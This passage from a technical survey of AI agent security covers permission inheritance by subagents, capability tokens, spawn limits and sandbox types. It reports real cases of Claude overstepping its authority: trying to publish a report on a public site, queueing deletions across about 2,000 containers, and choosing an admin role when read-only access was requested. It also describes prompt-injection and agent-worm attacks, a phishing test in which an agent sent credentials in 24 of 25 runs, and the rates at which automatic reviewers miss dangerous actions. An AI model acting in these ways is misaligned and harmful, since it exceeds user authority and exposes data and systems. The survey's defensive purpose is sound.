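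Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, track the data while a command runs, so the system doesn't have to predict the command's effects. A monitor in the kernel notes which files the command opens, and a proxy notes which servers it contacts. Each source has a label that states whether it is trusted and who may read it. FLOWSH combines them:

*L*(command) = *L*(context) ⊔ *L*(arguments) ⊔ *L*(files opened) ⊔ *L*(servers contacted)

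The symbol ⊔ means the result keeps the restrictions of all its parts, so a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read whatever the command derives from both. FLOWSH saves the label with every file the command writes, so the restrictions persist into later sessions.

FLOWSH keeps a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes. It then applies them, or asks for approval if they break a rule, such as one that keeps untrusted data out of startup files. It checks network requests before they leave because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. In the tests, a request could go out without approval if the command's label was trusted or the destination was allowed to read the data. An agent that had read both a stranger's web page and a private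 design document would therefore need approval to contact a public site, but an agent that had read only one of them would not.

Kim and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the model once it has read an injection. All 51 such attacks succeeded in a sandbox that allowed every operation, and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol completed 61.8% with FLOWSH and 77.9% in the permissive sandbox when no approvals were available.

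When FLOWSH could ask for approval, the model completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, with 0.4 requests per completed task, compared with 9.7 for an agent that had to ask before every action the permissive sandbox could not guarantee was safe. Of the 86 runs that still failed with FLOWSH, 21 failed because the prototype stops all background processes when a command ends, a limitation that a later version might remove. FLOWSH also made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

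Tasks that need both untrusted text and private data remain difficult. Kim and colleagues also tested 17 office tasks, three times each. Without approvals, all 24 runs succeeded on tasks that needed at most one of the two, but only 6 of 27 succeeded on tasks that needed both. Approvals raised the 6 to 21, but the tests used an ideal approver who recognised every attack.

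## What authority does a subagent get?

An agent that has to read a stranger's text and also handle private data could leave the reading to a subagent. Whether this is safer depends on what the subagent may do and how much its parent trusts its answer. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, a subagent could write files wherever its parent could.

### How one agent starts another

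The parent's model makes a tool call whose main argument is a task in plain language, such as "find out why the login test fails". The harness builds a new message list from a system prompt and this task, and runs the loop on it. The child's tool calls and their results go into this new list. When the child finishes, the harness adds its final message, the report, to the parent's list.

The parent doesn't see the rest of the child's list, which is much of the reason for using subagents. A child can read 50 files and return one paragraph, leaving the parent's limited context free for the main task. Some products can run several children at once, but in OpenHands, according to Li and colleagues, the parent waits while its subtasks run one after another.

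A model writes both the task a parent agent gives its subagent and the report the subagent returns, and either can carry an attack. If an injection has misled the parent, the subagent receives the attacker's wishes as its task. A misled subagent can pass the injection up to the parent in its report.

### What a child inherits

Li and colleagues tested whether a subagent could write a file outside the workspace when its parent could. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in three permission modes each, with five runs per mode. In all 45 runs, the subagent could write there exactly when its parent could.

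A child therefore had the same limits on writing files as its parent. Even a child started only to summarise a web page could change any file its parent could. The experiment covered only file writes. Network access and credentials may pass to children by other rules, although a child that runs commands under the same user account as its parent can often read that user's secrets anyway.

Letting a subagent inherit its parent's permissions is convenient for developers, because the subagent rarely fails for lack of a permission and nobody has to work out in advance what it will need. But a subagent that has been misled can misuse the permissions it inherited.

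### Who wrote this report?

The harness labels each report to show the parent's model which agent wrote it. Li and colleagues tested these labels by having a child write a false one, naming a different sender, into its own report.

Claude Code indented every line of the report and rewrote the false label. Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a JSON string, which encodes quotation marks and line breaks so the text can't appear to end early. A false label could not pass as real in either product. Codex CLI placed the report unchanged under a plain-text label, where a forged "Sender:" line looked the same as a real one.

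None of the three products authenticates the sender, and the experiment did not measure whether a forged label changes what the parent does. Even a genuine label identifies only the agent that wrote the report, not the web pages or files that influenced it. A child that copies an attacker's sentence from a web page will send it under the child's own correct label.

### Subagents as a barrier

Anthropic describes subagents as a possible defence, because a child can read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of the raw text. Suppose a child reads 20 booking pages and returns the cheapest hotel's name and price. If the harness accepts only a number as the price, an injection can make the price wrong but can't put an instruction there. The name is harder to protect because it is free text and could contain an instruction to the parent. The harness could check it against a list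 of known hotels.

This is close to the two-model designs described earlier, but the reading model in those designs has no tools, while an ordinary subagent may have inherited a shell. An injection can then do damage through the subagent without reaching the parent. A subagent is a useful barrier only if it also has less authority than the agent it protects.

Anthropic also warns that a system may trust a subagent's report more than a raw tool result because the report came from one of the system's own agents. An attacker then gains by going through the subagent. The few attacks that still got past CaMeL relied on this kind of misplaced trust between agents.

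A harness could instead give each report the trust level of the least trusted input the child had read, much as FORGE's labels do. But the parent would then have to treat useful reports with caution too. If a child reads an error message and recommends a repair command, that command is also derived from untrusted text.

### How instructions spread between agents

Some attacks take over one agent and use it to reach others. Lee and Tiwari named this problem "prompt infection", and Jha and colleagues also studied it in a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. Li and colleagues regard these attacks as ordinary prompt injection, spread through messages whose sender label is only text. They trace two self-propagating attacks, an agent "worm" and a cascade that began with a single image, to the same missing boundary.

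An attack can spread more easily when a compromised agent sends text to more agents. If it sends instructions to *k* others, and each follows them with probability *p*, it compromises *kp* others on average. With five recipients and a 10% probability, the average is 0.5, and the attack tends to die out. At 30%, the average is 1.5, and the attack can spread through the whole system. This estimate assumes that agents respond independently. That is optimistic when they all run the same language model, because text that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

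Agents can also infect each other without exchanging messages. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all three products loaded text that an agent had written to a memory file into the model's input at the next session. If the file belonged to the user rather than to one project, the text appeared in every project.

Chat channels can have the same effect. After an internal security exercise in February 2026, Anthropic staff shared a hostile prompt on Slack to discuss how it had worked. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

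### Passing on less than one holds

The alternative to inheritance is attenuation, which means passing on less authority than one holds. A child should receive only the authority that its parent holds and its task needs:

*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(task)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two. Suppose that at 14:00 a parent starts a child to repair a failing test.

| | Parent holds | Task needs | Child receives |
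|---|---|---|---|
| Files to read | `/project` and `/notes` | `/project` | `/project` |
| Files to change | `/project` | `/project/tests` | `/project/tests` |
| Network addresses | `packages.example` and `mail.example` | `packages.example` and `docs.example` | `packages.example` |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 14:30 | 14:30 |

The child can't read the notes or send mail, because the repair requires neither. It can't open `docs.example` either, even though the documentation there would help, because the parent can't pass on access it doesn't have. The child has to report the problem and let someone with that access decide. The same rule applies if the child starts its own agent, so no agent can have more authority than the one that started it.

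Someone still has to decide which permissions the task needs. If the parent's model decides, a prompt injection can mislead it into giving the child all of the parent's authority, which is no worse than inheritance. CapScope avoids this risk by fixing the permissions before an agent opens any file.

A list of permissions can also understate a child's authority. The child in the example is allowed to change tests, and the parent might run them later. Hostile code in a test would then run with the parent's access to the notes and mail, making the parent a confused deputy. The parent could prevent this by running the changed tests under the child's limits.

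### Tokens that their holder can narrow

Inside one harness, a table of each agent's permissions is enough, because the harness starts every subagent and carries out every tool call. When agents use separate services, each request has to carry the agent's permissions. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a signed token that identifies the agent, the person or agent who granted the right, the service it is for and the limits on its use. The service can check all of this itself before it acts.

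A parent that starts many short-lived children would waste time if it had to ask the issuer for a new token for each one. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid these requests. According to *Vouchsafe* (2026), they use nested HMACs. An HMAC is a short code computed from a key and a message. Nobody can produce the code without the key or recover the key from the code. A simplified macaroon works as follows.

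1. The issuer has a secret key *K* and a permission *m*, such as "use the file service". It computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *m*) and gives *m* and *s*₀ to the parent.
2. The parent adds a limit *c*₁, such as "only files in `/project`", and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁).
3. The parent gives the child *m*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀.
4. The file service, which knows *K*, recomputes both codes. If the last one matches, it applies the limit and carries out the request.

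The child can add another limit in the same way, using *s*₁ as the key. To remove the first limit, it would need *s*₀, which it can't derive from *s*₁.

The weakness is in step 4, because a service needs the issuer's secret key to check a macaroon, so every service that can check one can also forge one (Prakash 2026, *AIP*). Biscuit, a later kind of token, uses public-key signatures instead, which a service can check with a public key that can't create new signatures.

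Prakash also criticises macaroons for being unable to express conditions such as time limits and budgets. This seems too strong for time limits, since *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an expiry condition as the usual practice. The drawback it identifies is that this expiry covers the whole macaroon. Its design gives each permission a separate expiry, so the child in the example could lose network access after five minutes and keep access to its files for the full half hour. The design also preserves the record of who delegated to whom, which a service can consider when deciding whether to allow a request.

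*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* notes that whether one permission is narrower than another depends on the domain. Mathematics alone can't establish it. A file service can check that `/project/tests` is inside `/project`, but a calendar service would need a rule stating that permission to see when someone is free is narrower than permission to read their appointments.

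### What changes over HTTP

A harness can identify the parent of a child it starts, but an agent that receives an HTTP request from another company's agent has only the information in that request. It needs proof of who is calling, on whose behalf and within what limits. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, gives each agent a card that describes it. But according to Prakash, agents declare the identity on the card themselves, and nothing attests to it.

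Prakash proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which can carry the same token over MCP, A2A and ordinary HTTP. For a chain of agents, the token is a series of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum depth of delegation. Each agent that delegates work adds a block with its own name, the recipient's name, the purpose and the narrower permissions. A token fails the check if any block allows more than the previous one. The agent that finishes the work can add a last block with its cost and a fingerprint of the result.

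The checks take little time compared with running a model. In a test with several agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. AIP also rejected all 600 attempted attacks in six categories, such as exceeding the depth limit. However, AIP's tokens offer no protection against an injected agent that uses a valid token for something the token permits.

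Many organisations would rather extend OAuth, the standard that most web services already use to grant limited access. Darinor (2026) explains in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* that in an OAuth token exchange, an agent trades the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for them. The original token can also list which agents may act for the user, and the authorization server refuses the exchange to any agent not listed.

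The sources disagree about how much of the delegation chain remains after a token exchange. Prakash argues that the new token contains no record of earlier steps. But Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* explains that the entries for acting agents can be nested, so the token can hold the whole chain. The standard therefore allows a record but doesn't require services to act on it, and Darinor says that nobody enforces the chain yet.

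Sources disagree in a similar way about Transaction Tokens, a draft extension of OAuth for requests that pass through several services. NIST's *Back to the Future* presents them as a way to help narrow authority each time an agent delegates it. Prakash, writing some months earlier, found no rules in the draft for narrowing authority, so each service received the same authority as the one before. The draft may have changed in the meantime.

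Token exchange requires a request to a server for every child, which adds delay but lets the organisation refuse or record the request. A macaroon or Biscuit token can be passed to a child without contacting a server, but the issuer may then have no record that the child exists. Without that record, the issuer has no simple way to cancel only the child's token, so such tokens should expire quickly.

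### An identity of its own, or the user's?

All of these formats leave open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as its user. Acting as the user is the easiest to set up because the agent logs in with the user's account and other services don't have to change.

When an agent uses an employee's credentials, logs don't distinguish its actions from the employee's. In Darinor's example, an agent compromised by prompt injection exports a customer list, and every log shows a legitimate employee doing it. Nobody can withdraw the agent's access without locking the employee out too. For these reasons, NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

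Claude Cowork already partly separates the agent's credentials from the user's. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. For each session, the virtual machine receives a token with fewer permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. Anthropic considers the wider question unsettled and suggests that the answer may combine both approaches.

An agent that has only its own identity can expose data to users who aren't allowed to see it. If a company's agent may read every department's files, for example, an employee could ask it for a file that the employee may not open. In simple cases like this, a service can check both identities and allow only what both may do, which is the same overlap rule that applies to parent and child agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues,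 2026) raises the harder question of how a system can tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources.

Subagents are also harder to identify because some exist for only a few seconds. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. Prakash would use both kinds. A long-lived agent has an address under its owner's web domain, while a short-lived child uses a public key as its identity and needs no registration. The key can show that two requests came from the same agent, but the reason to trust that agent has to come from its parent's signed delegation.

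Researchers also disagree about whether agents need a new system. Kalyanasundaram (2026) agrees that agents should have their own identities, but argues for extending existing identity standards, which engineers have spent twenty years hardening. Prakash counters that none of the approaches he surveyed has more than four of the seven properties he considers necessary. He chose the seven properties himself, and AIP is the only entry in his comparison that has them all. His case is strongest for chains that cross company boundaries. He accepts that OAuth is the better choice when a person logs in to a service within one organisation.

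NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on the question but has not settled it. Its February 2026 concept paper (Booth et al.) asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to a person. It covered agents within an enterprise and left out external agents from untrusted sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. A series of posts followed, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

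The project was still collecting comments in November, when NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed a summary of the responses and plans for a draft project description. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the centre now uses where the concept paper had "AI".) Companies are already acting before the project is finished. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports that Nvidia has added such controls to a platform built around OpenShell, its software for restricting running agents.

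### How many agents can one request start?

Even children with very little authority can do harm by their number. If every agent starts *b* children, down to depth *d*, the total including the first agent is:

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

If each agent can spawn five subagents, a depth limit of four allows 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents in total, and a depth limit of one allows six.

A limit on each agent's own loop doesn't prevent this growth. OpenFang stops a loop after 50 passes per message. If each of the 781 agents received one message and used all its passes, they would make 39,050 calls to the model, compared with 300 for six agents. The owner pays for every call, so an attacker can cost the owner money without stealing anything. An agent that misunderstands its task can run up the same bill by accident.

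| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How far delegation can continue | One agent can start thousands of direct children |
| Agents running at once | Load on the machine and the model account | New children can replace finished ones indefinitely |
| Total agents per request | The size of the whole tree | A few agents can still run long and costly loops |
| Time | Tasks that never finish | Many agents can spend a lot in a few minutes |
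| Tokens for the whole tree | The cost of the request | A harmful action may need very few tokens |

Li and colleagues found no limit on subagent depth and no token budget in the agents they mapped. This finding comes mainly from documentation, not from attempts to start large trees of agents, and a new release could change it, so owners should check the settings of the version they run. OpenFang has a budget component as well as limits on passes and tool time. AIP puts limits on depth and spending, along with an expiry, into the token. Prakash's example sets a maximum depth of three, which would still allow 156 agents if each agent had five children.

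Budgets need a different rule from other permissions. A parent can let five children read the same file without increasing what any of them can reach. But if it has 1 million tokens left and gives each child a ceiling of 1 million, together they can spend 5 million, even though no child has a higher ceiling than its parent. The parent has to divide the budget, or the harness has to keep one running total for the whole tree. A spending ceiling in a signed token has the same weakness when children use different services, because no service has a record of what the others have charged.

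The harness, not the prompt, should enforce all of these limits. A time limit works only if the harness can stop what a child has started, which some products fail to do. Stopping a tree of agents when it runs out of tokens may leave a set of file changes half finished. A harness could hold back part of the budget for the first agent to check the files and tell the user what remains to be done.

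## Can the model, the user or an automatic reviewer stop a harmful action?

Limits on tools, permissions and budgets don't stop a harmful action that falls within them. Recognising such an action takes judgement, which can come from the model that proposes it, the user who approves it, or a second model that reviews it. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the products it measured.

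### A model that resists injection

Training has made prompt injection much harder. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be:

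1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Repeating an attack raises the chance of success less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that resists one attack on a task will often resist the next, and successes are concentrated in a few weak tasks. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working on 6% of the tasks and no chance on the others. The success rate across all tasks is then 0.12% for one attempt and 5.2% for 100. Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures improves with each attempt.

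The 0.1% is rounded, so it can't show whether attempts are independent. A true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% over 100 independent attempts. Figures for an older model are stronger evidence that attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, whereas 100 independent attempts would have reached 99%.

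Attack success rates also depend on the strength of the attacker. Gray Swan trains an attacking program called Shade on 40 coding tasks, then gives it 200 attempts at each. In its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that 2.7% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and that Shade failed every attempt on 13 of the 40 tasks. A stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 91% of attempts. Probes that inspect tool results for injections cut this to 18%, but with or without them, the stronger version succeeded at least once on every task.

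Yet The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the same model in 129 browser scenarios. The results are compatible because Shade had practised on the same tasks it was tested on. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive assumption, since real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk detection with each attempt. It also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

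The stronger Shade succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but all the successful attacks were on answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard sends requests that look like hacking to that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An owner who chooses an agent for its resistance to injection therefore needs to know which model will answer.

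Even a very low success rate matters when attacks take little effort. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand agents' inboxes, and at 0.1%, one agent on average would obey it.

### When the user pastes in the attack

In February 2026, during a controlled exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

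Claude's defences against injection rely on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would also have followed it. A permission request might not have helped either, since the employee had already decided to run the prompt. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

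Anthropic has since added a partial safeguard to auto mode, its automatic reviewer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, which includes sending secrets outside. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Because the rule applies whatever the user wants, it could catch a pasted attack, but only if the reviewer recognises what the action does.

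### What users approve

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

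Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may find plans easier to judge than single commands, because a plan states the purpose of the work.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

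The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers at their usual work may be more careful. But in June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, the same fault as in OpenFang's example. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

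A sandbox reduces approval fatigue because users don't have to approve commands that can't reach anything valuable. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

### Who can judge a shell command?

Anthropic considers approval workable in Claude Code because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands. It doesn't expect the same of people who use Claude Cowork for office work. Its example is this command:

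```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

A shell command can search a folder and its subfolders for files whose names end in `.tmp`, then delete them with `rm`. A user who doesn't know `rm` would see only a search for temporary files. Cowork therefore runs code inside a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on the user's understanding.

A developer can also misjudge a command, since its effect may depend on files and variables that the request doesn't show. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to watch the overall work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic expects this kind of oversight to become harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups. Interrupting the agent is also too slow to stop a deletion that takes a second.

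### How auto mode decides

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode handles a tool call.

1. The harness applies fixed rules. Reading and searching files need no review, nor do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. Auto mode suspends any rule of the user's that would let arbitrary code run unreviewed.
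2. All other actions go to a classifier, a language model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check objects, the model examines the action again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output so that the decision depends on what the agent does and what the user asked for.

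Subagents need an extra check because each one receives its task as if from a user. A reviewer that saw only the subagent's messages would therefore treat the task as authorised by the user. To prevent this, auto mode reviews the task before the subagent starts and can refuse it. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent finishes, but then it only adds a warning to the report.

### What auto mode misses

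Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| Error | Cases tested | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
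| Overeager action missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leak missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

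If an agent attempts 20 overeager actions and the reviewer misses 17% of them, an average of 3.4 will go ahead. Assuming independent misses, the chance that the reviewer stops all 20 is:

0.83²⁰ ≈ 2.4%

At least one of 20 overeager tool calls would therefore get through about 98% of the time. Most tool calls aren't overeager, so a user might take many sessions to reach 20. The 17% rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

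Other tests gave very different miss rates. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions.

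Auto mode still did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because people who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work, and a model graded the harm.

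An automatic reviewer can stop many attacks when the model is less resistant to them. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.0% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer. With three Claude models, 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none with it, so the test shows little about how much auto mode helps.

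### When the reviewer gives no answer

A reviewer that depends on a remote model will sometimes fail to return a decision. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure for the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI, including an empty reply, a dropped connection and a 100-second wait. Both reviewers retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action every time. Blocking is the safe choice, but an outage at the model's provider can then stop the agent's work.

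The same experiment tested the reviewers on harmless actions, with gpt-6.1-sol making the decisions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Claude Code's approved 14 of 15 and classified the other, an action on a test file, as irreversible destruction.

Both reviewers read text written by the agent they judge, since they have to see the proposed action. Codex CLI's reviewer also receives the agent's justification and tool output. Li and colleagues conclude that such a reviewer belongs to the same trust domain as the agent. Such a reviewer also fails Anderson's third test for a reference monitor, because nobody can verify in advance how a language model will decide.

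### Harm inside permitted actions

The best argument for using judgement is that many harmful actions break no fixed rule. Anthropic describes three cases in which auto mode stopped Claude during the company's own work. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

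An agent that manages a computing cluster needs permission to stop jobs, and one that sets up accounts needs permission to assign roles. A sandbox can't distinguish the right job from the wrong one, because that depends on what the user asked for. In one incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. An owner could forbid the agent to cancel any jobs, but then it couldn't do the task.

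Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its own testers caught few dangerous commands. Someone who checks one important change a day is in a better position to spot a problem than someone answering their fiftieth request. Owners can have people review such changes, as well as plans, and leave routine commands to the automatic reviewer.

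### Why judgement can't limit the worst case

A resistant model, an attentive user and a good reviewer all make a harmful action less likely, but none of them reduces the damage if the action goes ahead. In the earlier example of an agent that could ruin a database, a reviewer that catches 83% of failures would cut the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.017 hours per task, but the largest possible loss would still be the 1,000 hours needed to rebuild the database.

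More checks of the same kind would lower the expected loss further, although they may fail together, as the model and the user did in the phishing exercise. The owner can lower the largest possible loss only by changing what the agent can reach, for example by giving it read-only access to the database.

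## How strong are the different kinds of sandbox?

An owner can limit what an agent reaches by running it in a sandbox, but how well the limit holds depends on the sandbox. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host they expose to the code inside. A program opens files, starts other programs and uses the network by sending the kernel requests called system calls. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in the code that handles any of them might let a program take over the kernel and with it the whole machine.

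### Six kinds of sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups sandboxes by where the boundary lies: in the host's kernel, in the runtime of a programming language, or in a separate kernel that serves only the sandbox. The table is ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Its start-up times are approximate figures from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

| Kind | What enforces the limit | What it shares with the host | Start-up | Other costs |
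|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules on a process | The host's kernel | The kernel and any permitted files | 6–30 ms | Each tool needs rules for the files it uses |
| WebAssembly | A language runtime | The runtime and the functions it offers | Not given | Many existing programs won't run |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel | 300 ms (Docker) | Disk images to build and update |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A small part of the host kernel's interface | 200 ms | Slower files and network |
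| Virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor | The processor and virtual devices | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Memory, and extra work to share files |
| Confidential virtual machine | The processor and its firmware | The processor, whose time the host still allocates | Not given | Special hardware |

Prasakis considers small virtual machines stronger than containers, but finds no simple ranking for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a detailed policy on each program. A process under tight rules may have fewer ways to attack the kernel than one in a loosely configured container. Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine, starts faster than a Docker container, so stronger sandboxes don't always start more slowly.

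### Kernel rules on a process

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a Linux feature that lets any process, even one without special privileges, restrict its own access to files and the network. A related feature, seccomp, blocks chosen kinds of system call. The launcher bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the machine's files and processes. Seatbelt does a similar job on a Mac.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces every rule the owner can set in advance, such as which folders a program may read. When a decision depends on the particular request, such as where a connection is going, the kernel pauses the program and passes the request to a supervisor, a separate process that checks requests against a policy and performs the allowed ones. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection,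 so the program can't substitute another address after the check.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Redis ran as fast inside Sandlock as it did without a sandbox, but in Docker it ran at about 76% of that speed. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle every network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. An agent's owner wouldn't notice this delay, because a call to a model takes at least 100 milliseconds.

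Sandlock allowed and refused the right actions in ten tests of its rules, but Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no flaw an attacker can use. They recommend a small virtual machine when one computer runs hostile programs from several customers.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a runtime. These programs can't make system calls directly and can call only the functions that the runtime provides. According to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer for Broad Confidential Computing Adoption* (2025), WebAssembly runs at nearly the speed of ordinary code and exposes less to attack than a container.

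agentOS, a beta product from the company Rivet, runs agents' code in WebAssembly and in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome. Rivet's *Security Model* explains that each agent gets a file system held in memory and has no network access until the owner grants it. The runtime also freezes precise clocks during a run, because hostile code can sometimes infer secrets from small differences in timing.

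Rivet states that code cannot escape to the host, but warns on the same page that the product is still under security review. Several agents may share one host process by default, so a flaw in the runtime could expose all of them. Compatibility is the larger practical limit, because an agent in agentOS can run only the commands that its owner has supplied in a suitable form, while a coding agent may need any compiler or package its project uses.

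### Containers and gVisor

A container can run most Linux software unchanged. The host's kernel keeps containers apart and handles their system calls. Google's open-source gVisor project warns that containers "are not a sandbox", because a single kernel flaw can be enough for a program to escape.

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. As gVisor's *Security Model* explains, the Sentry answers the program's system calls itself and may make only a restricted set of its own. An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry first, then find a flaw in the few host functions it can reach. The same page warns that an attacker may not need to do either if the sandbox can contact a vulnerable service on the host.

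This extra layer slows some work more than others. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that use files or the network heavily are expected to slow down, while programs that mostly calculate should lose little or no speed. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and a slowdown of about 20–40% when reading files in sequence. These delays mattered little there because each model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. They would matter more to a coding agent that builds large projects, because a build can read thousands of files between two model calls.

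### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the host's memory and processor time among virtual machines, and a monitor program imitates devices such as disks and network cards. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the processor to reach the host.

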